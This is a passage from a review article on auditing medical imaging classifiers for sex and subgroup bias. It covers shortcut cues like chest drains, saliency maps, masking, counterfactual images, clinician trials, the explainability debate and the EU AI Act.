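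Knowing the cause makes a targeted repair possible. In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) trained a network on data in which 75% of patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, against 25% of the others. On ill patients without a drain and healthy patients with one, its AUROC was 0.23, far worse than guessing. They then recalibrated the scores separately for images with and without drains, as though the disease were equally common in both. AUROC on these patients rose to 0.73 without retraining, so the network's features already contained signs of the disease. On ill patients with a drain and healthy patients without one, it fell from 0.995 to about the same level, because the drain no longer helped. The test sets were small, the method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, and Kina and Petersen did not check whether it narrows the gap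 between women and men.

The main alternative to drains as an explanation for sex gaps is a shared threshold, though both explanations can be true. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared women and men within strata, such as patients from the same hospital, no sex difference in AUROC was significant in any of 117 models, but differences in FPR were significant in 101 to 107 of them. However, an AUROC difference had to exceed about 0.035 to be significant in a typical model, so the comparison could easily miss a gap the size of those in the drain calculation. Drains can also cause FPR gaps. If more healthy men than healthy women have drains, a network that relies on drains will produce more false positives in men, and a separate threshold for each sex would hide that reliance without removing it.

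### What a map could have contributed

A chest drain is not a sex trait, even if it is more common in one sex. An auditor who compared women's and men's saliency maps looking for breasts, ribs or body shape would have been examining the wrong features.

The average maps would barely differ either. Suppose every NIH image of a collapsed lung with a drain has 20% of its saliency on the drain. With the shares above, the average share on drains would be 9.9% in men and 8.6% in women. This 1.3-point difference is a third of the 3.9-point difference that Haupt and colleagues measured in the share inside the lungs. Drains also run through different parts of the chest in different patients, so averaging the maps would blur them.

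Individual maps are more promising. If a healthy patient received a high score and the map showed heat along a drain, a radiologist might immediately suspect that the model was relying on the drain. But the map could also fail to highlight the drain. In the tests with radiologists' outlines, Grad-CAM's peak fell on medical devices in only about a third of cases, even though that network's task was to detect them.

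Saliency maps might have been most useful within the slices where the model performed worst. Olesen and colleagues discovered the cables by looking through the images, and maps that highlighted the cables could have helped them do so sooner. But the finding that drains are more common in men and the test with equal shares both required someone to label and count the drains, which a map can't do.

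### Searching for groups that the records don't name

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) later used slice discovery on a larger scale in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, which studied a classifier for enlarged hearts on 223,228 radiographs with unusually rich patient records. Accuracy was 0.88 for men and 0.87 for women, so an ordinary audit by sex would have found little. The team's software sorted the test images into 15 groups, with accuracy ranging from 0.61 to 0.92. Across groups based on recorded traits, such as age, race or the direction of the beam, accuracy ranged only from 0.80 to 0.94.

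In one group, made up mainly of men with a high body mass index, the classifier detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, compared with 48% in men overall. Another group included many patients with pacemakers, and the classifier's accuracy on it was 0.76. Retraining the network to do better on that group raised balanced accuracy for patients with pacemakers from 70.0% to 73.2%. This gain was modest and was measured on a small set of labelled images.

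Some of the contrast comes from the method itself, because the software used the classifier's own scores to form the groups. In the worst group, sensitivity was 0.98 and specificity 0.02. Any group of images scoring above the threshold will have high sensitivity and low specificity, since the classifier calls all of them ill. Accuracy in such a group is the share of those calls that are correct. Olesen and colleagues' method is less prone to this problem in one respect, because it separates ill and healthy patients first, but it also groups images by features that determine the score.

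To check the software, Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to the images, and it separated all four combinations of the two. Real groups were harder to interpret. Two groups with similar profiles differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and nothing in the records explained why. The team states that its analysis finds associations but does not establish causes.

### Covering part of the image

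Once an auditor suspects a region, the simplest test is to cover it. Sourget et al. covered the lungs with a rectangle in images from PadChest, a Spanish dataset, and trained networks on what was left. AUROC was still at least 0.85 for pleural effusion and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only year of birth, sex and beam direction reached 0.72 and 0.60, so the networks had used other information from outside the covered area. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs identified 2 of 35 cases.

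The team also trained networks on complete images and then covered parts of the test images. These networks performed better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. This doesn't necessarily mean they relied on features unrelated to disease, because some evidence of disease lies at the edge of the lungs. When the team widened the visible area around the lungs, the networks performed almost as well as on complete images.

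Covering a region can also add information to an image. In a companion experiment, the networks received eye photographs with everything but the optic disc covered. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in one class but not the other, AUROC rose to 1.0 because the size of that area alone identified the class. In a sex audit, a mask over the breasts would be larger in most women than in men, and the network might likewise react to the mask. An auditor therefore needs a control patch of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image, as in Jaheen's test of reliance on breast lesions.

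### Changing the patient's sex in the image

Counterfactual images let an auditor test a classifier without covering part of the radiograph with a blank patch. A generative model learns from many radiographs how images vary with recorded sex. For a given patient, it infers a compact description of everything else in the image, then uses it to redraw the radiograph with the sex switched. The auditor checks whether the classifier's prediction changes.

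Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked such redrawn images against real patients. They trained pneumonia classifiers on one sex only and measured how much average precision (a summary of the precision-recall curve) changed on real patients of the other sex, matched for age and the presence of pneumonia. The change on redrawn images had a correlation of 0.85 with the change on real patients, and the two went in the same direction in 83% of comparisons. For ordinary image alterations, such as contrast or blur, the correlation was at most about 0.47. The redrawn images captured the drop in performance on men better than the less consistent changes on women.

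So the redrawn images are realistic enough to predict something about real performance, but they don't isolate anatomy. Stammel and colleagues warn that an edit to recorded sex may also change other features correlated with sex in the data, including shortcuts. A generator trained on data like those of Olesen and colleagues could learn that men are more likely to have a drain, and add a faint one when it turns a woman's X-ray into a man's. A higher score would then look like reliance on male anatomy even though the network had responded to the drain.

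Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, tested whether generated radiographs reveal a bias of known strength. They generated 16 versions of each radiograph, covering both sexes at eight ages, and planted biases of increasing strength in classifiers for pleural effusion. On average, the ordinary loss on real images rose at 6.33 of the nine increases in bias, while the average loss over the generated versions rose at 8.66.

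Ranking classifiers from less to more biased is easier than judging a single one. When the team trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, the redrawn images flipped 14.3% of the decisions of the classifier without a planted bias. They flipped 15.8% of the decisions of the classifier with the strongest planted sex bias, even though the team had dropped 95% of the ill men and healthy women from its training data. The effect of sex may have been diluted because the edits changed both age and sex. Some of the flips in both classifiers may also have come from unnatural details in the redrawn images. A useful control would be to redraw each image without changing sex or age and count how many decisions still flip.

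### Varying how strongly a network encodes a trait

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* introduced shortcut testing, which changes the network instead of the image. The researchers gave a chest radiograph classifier a second output that predicts the patient's age. During training, they strengthened or reversed that output's influence on the shared features, using 25 settings with five random seeds each. The resulting 125 networks ranged from strong to weak encoding of age. If a network uses age as a shortcut, the gaps in error rates between ages should shrink as the encoding weakens.

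For pleural effusion, networks that predicted age less accurately were slightly fairer, with a rank correlation of −0.224 between age-prediction error and unfairness. The correlation grew to −0.668 when the team strengthened the link between age and effusion in the training data, and it was no longer significant when they removed the link. Networks that encoded age about equally well could also differ greatly in fairness. Error rates changed by about 1.6% per decade of life with the link removed, compared with 47% when the link was strong. This supports the earlier warning that encoding age is, on its own, weak evidence that a network uses it.

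In a skin classifier, performance on acne varied strongly with age, but the test found no significant shortcut. The researchers suggest other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. However, the correlation for acne (−0.177, p = 0.075) was not far from the one that counted as a shortcut for effusion (−0.224, p = 0.016). The researchers say that the test detects whether a shortcut is present but does not measure its impact.

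These experiments covered age and race, but an auditor could run the same test for sex. It would probably miss a gap caused by chest drains, because a network may still use the drain after its encoding of sex is weakened, and the gap could stay the same. The auditor would correctly conclude that sex itself is not the shortcut, but would still have to find the real one.

### How the methods compare with maps

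| Method | What the auditor needs | What a positive result supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | The network or many queries to it, and images of both sexes | The network may respond to something in this place | Doesn't identify the cue or connect it to errors |
| Slice discovery | True labels, image features and people to inspect the groups | Errors are concentrated in images that share some feature | Finds associations, and the feature may be hard to name |
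| Equalising a cue in the test set | Labels for the cue in both sexes | The gap depends on the cue or on something that goes with it | Requires a suspect, and shrinks the test set |
| Covering a region | Queries to the network and an outline of the region | The output depends on that region | The patch can affect the output itself |
| Counterfactual images | Queries to the network and a generator trained on many images with recorded sex | The output responds to the edited appearance | Edits can look unnatural or change other cues |
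| Shortcut testing | The training data, recorded traits and the means to train about 100 networks | The gap depends on how strongly networks encode the trait | Tests the training procedure, not the finished network |

Gradient-based maps take the least compute. Covering a region of the test images takes only a little more, and it measures the region's effect on the output, which a map can only suggest. A generator takes a lot of compute to train, but an auditor can reuse it for other classifiers on similar images. Shortcut testing is practical mainly for developers.

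A hospital that has bought a finished product usually can't retrain it and may not be able to see its internal features. The hospital can still cover regions of an image, use counterfactual images, or apply Bissoto and colleagues' version of slice discovery, which takes image features from a separate model and otherwise needs only the classifier's scores. To measure the errors in each group, the hospital needs the true labels.

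For the pneumonia classifier, equalising a cue may be the best first experiment. All the false alarms come from the 500 test images without pneumonia, so an auditor could label tubes, cables and pacemakers in just those images, then compare the false-alarm rates of women and men who have none of these devices. Labelling by hand should be feasible, since Olesen and colleagues labelled 400 images for cables that way. If the 7.2-point gap remained, devices would be an unlikely explanation, and fading the breast shadow would be a sensible next experiment.

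## Whether clinicians notice bias when shown maps

In most of the studies so far, researchers or their software compared the maps. In a hospital, the person who sees a map is usually a clinician diagnosing one patient. If clinicians could tell from a map that a model is using the wrong evidence, the maps would offer some protection even where nobody has audited the model.

### A trial with deliberately biased models

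Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether clinicians notice bias when shown maps in a randomised trial published in JAMA in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, they judged the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Each explanation was a heat map on the radiograph.

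Each clinician first read two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%, according to McKnight's Senior Living. They then read six more with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the team had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's own account, that one bias made the model predict a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Another bias involved body mass index. The maps showed the problem. In patients over 80, for example, they highlighted low bone density, a sign of age rather than infection.

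| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline (percentage points) | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no map | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with map | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with map | about −9 | about 64% |

The maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, and Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not significant. The maps may have helped slightly, but they clearly did not offset the harm. With the standard model, clinicians who saw maps did 1.5 points better than those who didn't, which could also be due to chance.

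The team assigned the maps at random, so comparing clinicians with and without them gives strong evidence about how a map affects a diagnosis. The comparisons with the baseline are a little weaker because the vignettes without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could have changed accuracy. Neither is likely to explain why accuracy rose with one model and fell sharply with the other.

Accuracy measures noticing only indirectly. A clinician might see heat in an odd place and still trust the score, or might reject a wrong score without looking at the map. To recognise the age bias, a clinician had to see heat on the bones, connect it with bone density, connect that with age, and conclude that the model was using age in place of signs of infection. Even then, the conclusion might not have seemed alarming, because pneumonia is more common in old age. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that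 clinicians have to understand what an explanation conveys, but the accuracy figures can't show which of these steps they failed at.

The trial did not test a bias by sex either. Jenna Wiens, one of its senior researchers, gave the hypothetical example of a model that learns from data in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, and then treats being female as a sign of lower risk. The map for such a model might highlight the breast shadow or the shape of the chest, and a clinician would have to make a similar chain of inferences to notice the bias.

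### Where heat maps improved accuracy

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, found a clear benefit from heat maps. They asked 113 US radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest radiographs each. All the radiologists saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map.

| | Score only | Score and heat map |
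|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Images with lesions correctly identified | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Sensitivity stayed at 90.4%, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that specificity rose from 67.8% to 77.2%, and that the AI alone had a specificity of 93%. Radiologists who simply deferred to the AI more would therefore have raised fewer false alarms even if they learned nothing from the maps. More deference should also have made them miss more lesions, since the AI missed 29% of them, but their sensitivity didn't fall. The maps may therefore have done more than increase trust. A third group shown meaningless maps would have helped to separate the effect of trust from any other effect of the maps.

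The radiologists with maps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes than those without. The difference could be due to chance, but an auditor would want maps to have the opposite effect. In a companion experiment, Siemens factory workers looked for defects in electronic products. Those with maps overruled 96.9% of wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for those without. The factory task was easier to check because the workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could see whether a component was missing from the spot a map highlighted. A radiologist who looks at the highlighted spot still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. To detect bias, a clinician must also work out why the model responded to that spot.

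A map that improves average accuracy can also widen a gap between groups. Let $f$ be the classifier's false-positive rate in a group, $a$ the probability that a radiologist accepts a false alarm, and $r$ the probability that a radiologist rejects a correct all-clear. The radiologist's own false-positive rate is then

$$af + r(1-f) = r + (a-r)f$$

so the fraction $a-r$ of any gap in the classifier's rates carries over to the radiologist's. Suppose the rates in Senoner and colleagues' experiment applied to the patients without pneumonia in the earlier example. Without maps, $a$ is 0.423 and $r$ is 0.276, and with maps they are 0.492 and 0.179. The maps would lower the radiologists' false-positive rate from about 32% to 27% in women and from 31% to 25% in men. But the gap between the sexes would grow from 1.1 to 2.3 points, because radiologists who follow the classifier more closely also reproduce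 more of its bias. The rates come from a different task and are averages over ill and healthy patients, so this is only an illustration. Still, a hospital that measured average accuracy alone would conclude that the maps had helped everyone.

Other studies found smaller benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

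Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested a more informative kind of explanation with 76 dermatologists. Their classifier, trained on dermatologists' annotations, named the features that suggested melanoma and marked where they were. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. They saw the same 16 images both times, always with the explanations second, so familiarity with the images may account for some of the gain. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The study suggests that explanations may help more when they name the features the model found, but it didn't compare this type with an ordinary heat map.

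### Reading a plausible map as confirmation

One proposed reason why maps fail to expose errors is that clinicians take a map that highlights a plausible area as confirmation of the diagnosis. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". That confidence is misplaced if the map highlights the lungs but the classifier is wrong.

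Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, tested this idea most directly. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, each shown with an AI suggestion, and the suggestions were right 70% of the time. A quarter of the suggestions came with no explanation, a quarter with a Grad-CAM map, a quarter with a written explanation and a quarter with both. Three radiologists had rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained.

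Averaged over all images, the type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect of an explanation depended on whether its quality matched that of the suggestion. When a good map accompanied a wrong suggestion, or a poor map accompanied a right one, accuracy was 4.9% lower than without an explanation. But poor maps for wrong suggestions helped participants spot the mistake.

This is reasonable evidence for the confirmation mechanism, though Kayser and colleagues did not assign good and poor maps at random. Images that get a wrong suggestion with a convincing map may be hard to read anyway. They partly allowed for this by grouping the images shown without explanations in a similar way, using ratings of the explanations that other participants saw. A stronger test would show different maps for the same image and suggestion.

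Written explanations were more misleading than maps. When the classifier's suggestion was wrong, participants who read a written explanation were 6.2% less accurate than those who saw a map. Participants also preferred the written explanations and ranked the model with maps last, although all the suggestions came from the same classifier. This matters for newer systems that describe their reasoning in fluent sentences.

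The confirmation mechanism is a particular problem for detecting subgroup bias. The network that responded only to lung brightness would produce maps confined to the lungs, so its false alarms in women would look well founded. A clinician would more readily question a map that highlighted a tag in the corner of the image.

Maps can also make clinicians reject a correct prediction. In one case from *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026), the AI correctly classified a lesion as malignant, but seven of eight readers thought its map focused on the wrong region. Seven of the eight kept their original benign diagnosis. The researchers selected this as one of four controversial cases, so it doesn't show how often such rejections happen. If maps are less accurate for one sex, clinicians may reject more correct predictions for that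 sex.

Low trust in maps doesn't necessarily protect clinicians from the model's mistakes. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 participants, mostly physicians with a few medical students. They rated heat maps 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, below the 3.24 for no explanation. Yet they made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, out of the eight explanation types tested. Each type appeared with only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis, so the difficulty of a single image could have produced that result. Across all types, half the participants trusted the AI's false diagnoses.

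Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, observed a similar pattern with 94 radiographers and radiography students, who looked for fractures and other abnormalities with help from a model that was right about only 12 of 21 examinations. Participants saw the model's heat maps first and its diagnosis afterwards. Their trust fell during the study, but the feedback did not improve their accuracy when the model was wrong.

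Much of clinicians' over-reliance on AI occurs even without saliency maps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which probably encouraged the radiologists to trust the later ones.

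If clinicians can't reliably detect wrong predictions, a hospital could try to hide them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, without showing them maps. In cases where most of the AI's predictions were wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the predictions. Hiding these predictions restored part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians who knew that the AI had withheld its opinion left more patients who needed treatment untreated. The experiment used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, which a system in clinical use can't do. A hospital that hid a classifier's output for one sex would have to check whether it had reduced false alarms but missed more disease.

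### From one patient to a comparison of groups

Auditing a classifier for bias means finding out whether it makes more mistakes in one group, and why, which is a different task from deciding at the bedside whether one patient has pneumonia. Each clinician in the 2023 trial saw three biased predictions, far too few to notice that a problem occurs mainly in one kind of patient.

Suppose saliency maps highlight areas outside the lungs in 40% of women and 20% of men. A clinician who sees one such map from a woman can conclude very little from it, because these maps are common in women and not rare in men. An auditor with 200 maps from each sex would find a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 11 to 29. The auditor would then know that the maps differ by sex, but would still have to rule out anatomy and case mix as explanations.

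The auditor might not need maps to find the bias. A model that gives a high pneumonia score to everyone aged 80 or over will have a false-positive rate near 100% in that age group. An auditor would see this at once in a table of errors by age, although hundreds of clinicians with maps mostly failed to compensate for it. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on clinicians to catch bias case by case, but much weaker evidence against using maps to investigate a gap an auditor has already found.

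Software can compute the group statistics. *Global Saliency* (2019) measured how much saliency fell on ink marks across a collection of skin-lesion images and compared the amounts between diagnoses. It also examined how accuracy changed after excluding images with a lot of saliency on the ink. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) sorts maps by spatial pattern and checks whether the resulting sets of images differ in error rate and subgroup makeup. It is meant to help auditors, but its experiments evaluate the patterns, not the decisions of people who use them.

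Software that looks for errors one image at a time has had less success. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tested whether maps help distinguish a classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones, using two network designs, three explanation methods and images from three sites. Adding maps to the classifier's own confidence barely improved error detection. For a detector calibrated before it reached the new hospital, the results rule out an improvement in AUROC of more than 0.011. The study had no human readers and did not test whether maps could explain a gap between women and men.

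No published experiment appears to have tested human auditors who compare maps between patient groups. The dog-breed study by Adebayo and colleagues came closest because its participants judged a model instead of a patient, but they saw explanations of individual predictions and no group statistics. A direct test would ask auditors to identify the biased networks in a set where some had a planted sex-linked cue. All auditors would see error rates for women and men, and half would also see average maps and regional scores for each sex. If the auditors with maps did no better, the maps would have added nothing to an ordinary subgroup audit.

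## What guidelines and regulators ask of explanations and fairness audits

If clinicians rarely detect a model's bias from its saliency maps, someone has to audit the model by subgroup. Laws, regulators' guidance and research guidelines increasingly call for developers to provide subgroup results and some explanation of a model's output, but they seldom specify how the two relate. *Beyond XAI* (2023) cites a count in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also mention fairness. This overlap is not evidence that explanations make models fairer.

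### The argument over explanations

One reason to combine explanations with fairness audits is that error rates show that a gap exists but not why. Xu and colleagues note that fairness metrics capture correlation and not causation, which makes it hard to say who or what is responsible for a gap. Of the 63 studies in their review, only seven looked for the sources of gaps, while 43 tried to reduce them and 19 measured them, with six studies counted twice. A developer who doesn't know the cause can still narrow a gap, but perhaps only by making the model worse for the other group. This is largely how the gap in false alarms narrowed when Haupt and colleagues retrained their pneumonia network.

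The best-known case against relying on such explanations is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They give the example of a heat map for pneumonia on a chest radiograph. The hottest area contains lung, part of the heart's outline and scanner texture, and the map doesn't show which of these affected the model's output. Doctors tend to assume that the model relied on the same features they would have. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanations give false reassurance about individual patients, and that developers should validate their models thoroughly in as many different populations as possible.

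Babic and colleagues made a similar argument in *Science* the same year. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they use the term "ersatz understanding" for the result when an explanation reveals little about the model's logic but makes users think they understand it better.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, answer seven such criticisms. They consider the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, because models should be validated thoroughly whether or not explanations are also needed. They list the discovery of biased outcomes in subgroups as one possible benefit of explanations. Developers could also use explanations to discard clinically implausible models before an expensive trial, or to decide which variables a trial should balance between its arms. In response to the objection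 that people misread explanations, they say that researchers also misread p-values, that nobody takes this as a reason to abandon significance tests, and that the remedy in both cases is training.

The comparison with p-values is weaker than it looks because heat maps have no known false-alarm rate. A significance test has one if its assumptions hold, so a trained user can work out how often it will mislead. In the planted-bias experiments, the maps of networks that ignored a tag often resembled those of networks that depended on it. Users can't learn an error rate from training if nobody has measured it for the model they are using.

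Cinà and colleagues also concede the main point about images, that a map marks a place without showing what the model recognised there. They base their defence of patient-level explanations on health records, where a variable such as body mass index or blood glucose has a clear meaning and a doctor can judge whether it should matter.

The two sides disagree less about audits than about bedside use. According to Cinà and colleagues, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful in the aggregate, so neither side opposes comparing maps across hundreds of women and men. But the concession about images also applies to averages, because averaging 500 maps doesn't identify the cue the classifier used.

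### What explanations can and can't establish about fairness

The most systematic examination of the supposed link is by Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*. They searched the literature up to September 2022, collected 175 articles that claim some connection between explanations and fairness, and sorted the claims into seven types:

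1. Explanations help achieve fairness in general.
2. They let people report whether a model meets a formal fairness criterion.
3. They let people find the sources of unfairness.
4. They let people reduce it.
5. They inform human judgements of fairness.
6. They make people perceive a model as fairer.
7. They let people build their own ideas of fairness into a model.

Deck and colleagues find that many of these claims are vague, lack a moral argument for the kind of fairness pursued, or exceed what the methods can do. The sixth also describes an odd goal. In one experiment they cite, explanations increased people's trust and sense of fairness even when the scenario had primed them to regard the model as unfair. Raising people's ratings of fairness doesn't help an audit, which needs those ratings to be accurate.

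The second and third claims matter most to an auditor. A model isn't necessarily fair because an explanation gives a low weight to sex or race, though researchers often conclude that it is. They are relying on "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it doesn't use the protected trait. Deck and colleagues explain that a model can treat groups unequally without using the trait, because other variables carry the same information. They add that if the groups differ in ways that matter to the prediction, a model may need the trait to treat them equally.

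A kidney test illustrates the second problem. Creatinine in the blood rises when the kidneys fail, but women tend to have less of it than men with equally healthy kidneys because they have less muscle. Suppose creatinine averages 1.4 units in men with kidney disease and 1.1 in women with it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. One model ignores sex and flags anyone at or above 1.2:

$$S = \text{creatinine} - 1.2$$

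It detects 84% of the ill men and 31% of the ill women. Another model adds 0.3 for women:

$$S = \text{creatinine} + 0.3 \times \text{female} - 1.2$$

The second model detects 84% of ill women and 84% of ill men. If healthy women's levels are also 0.3 lower than healthy men's, its false-positive rates are equal too. In a population that is half female, SHAP gives sex a contribution of zero in the first model, and of +0.15 for every woman and −0.15 for every man in the second. An auditor who judged fairness by the weight on sex would therefore pass the first model, which misses most of the ill women, and reject the second.

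The same reasoning applies to repairing a model. Deck and colleagues warn that forcing a model to ignore group-specific patterns can increase bias by favouring the patterns that hold for the majority. For example, if saliency maps showed extra heat on women's breast shadows and a hospital demanded a network without it, the change might remove a correction that the network needed.

Explanations are more useful where everyone agrees which features are legitimate. Deck and colleagues mention computer vision tasks in which researchers use explanations to check whether a model relies on the features it should. A model shouldn't rely on a chest drain, for example, because a drain isn't a legitimate sign of a collapsed lung under any fairness theory. The only difficulty then is the technical one of whether the map is faithful enough to show the drain.

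Researchers also disagree about what an audit is for. If regulators care only about outcomes, such as equal false-positive rates, they can measure those directly. Deck and colleagues cite work that considers explanations unnecessary for such audits and possibly misleading. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that outcomes aren't enough, because a model's outputs can meet every standard fairness criterion while its reasoning is deeply unfair. But the survey also emphasises the drawbacks of using post-hoc explanations to certify that reasoning is fair, so even on its view, comparing saliency maps would not be enough to show that a classifier's reasoning is fair.

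### Explanations from developers with something to gain

Auditors often depend on the developer for explanations, and developers have an interest in the result. Deck and colleagues describe several ways to make an unfair model look fair, which researchers call fairwashing. Because LIME and SHAP run the model on artificially altered records, a developer can add a component that recognises such records and gives harmless answers to them, while real patients get the biased predictions. A developer can also retrain the model so that explanations give less weight to a protected trait. In one experiment they cite, this made the outcomes even less fair. Cinà and colleagues reply that every technology can fail, and that auditors can defend against the first trick by not using unrealistic records in the SHAP calculation.

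A developer with several equally accurate models can, without tampering with anything, submit the one whose saliency maps differ least between subgroups. Suppose 20 training runs give networks with the same accuracy, and the difference between women's and men's maps averages 4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 between runs. The smallest difference among the 20 will be about 0.3 points on average. The developer could submit that network and report, using only accurate numbers, that its maps are virtually the same for both sexes.

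Developers can select networks for small error gaps in the same way. But an auditor who has new images with reliable diagnoses can measure those gaps again, and a favourable result that was due to luck will probably be weaker on new patients. The difference in maps may stay the same on new patients, because the developer has selected a real property of the network, but that property is only weak evidence of whether the network is fair.

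Deck and colleagues suggest treating explanations as one tool among many, and ask anyone who claims a fairness benefit to specify the method, the kind of fairness, the people who benefit and how the explanation produces the benefit. For the pneumonia classifier, the first three are easy to specify: the method is Grad-CAM, the kind of fairness is equal false-positive rates, and the person who benefits is a developer who could retrain the network. The fourth is hard, because the auditor would have to show how stronger highlighting of the lower chest in women's maps leads to a change that reduces false positives for women.

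### The EU AI Act

The most detailed binding rules on these questions are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product, which is the case for most AI in radiology. Four parts of the Act bear on an audit:

- **Article 10** requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is to be used.
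- **Article 13** requires instructions for use. Where appropriate, these must report performance for specific groups of people, and where applicable, they must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.
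- **Annex IV** requires technical documentation for the authorities, including the system's accuracy for specific groups.

A developer will have to document accuracy by group, but the EU AI Act does not prescribe saliency maps or any other kind of explanation. *Applications, image analysis, and interpretation of computer vision in medical imaging* (Matsuzaka and Iyoda, 2026) describes explainability as legally mandated in the EU. That is too strong for a pneumonia classifier, because Article 13 qualifies the requirement with "where applicable" and a developer might meet Article 14 with clear instructions and staff training. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them, but this right applies to a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and does not cover AI that is high-risk because it is a medical device.

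None of these provisions requires developers to compare explanations between groups. Article 10 deals with bias mainly as a data problem, while Articles 13 and 14 deal with interpretation mainly as a matter for the user. Neither approach clearly covers an auditor who wants to know why a finished network raises more false alarms in women.

#### When the rules start

Hospitals can't rely on these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were missing technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament research service's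 timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Developers who follow harmonised standards are legally presumed to comply, so the standards will probably shape subgroup audits in practice more than the Act's general wording does.

Many classifiers will stay outside the rules after 2028. If a developer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a pneumonia classifier in 2031 that has never had to comply. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which might cover some public hospitals. The exemption could also discourage developers from fixing bias, because they might lose it if they redesign a network to narrow a performance gap between the sexes.

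The amended Act also lets the European Commission limit some requirements, including Articles 10, 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

A separate proposal by the European Commission (2025) would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws, according to LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025). The Act's requirements on data, transparency and oversight take effect for Section B products only through those products' own legislation. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

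#### Permission to use sensitive data

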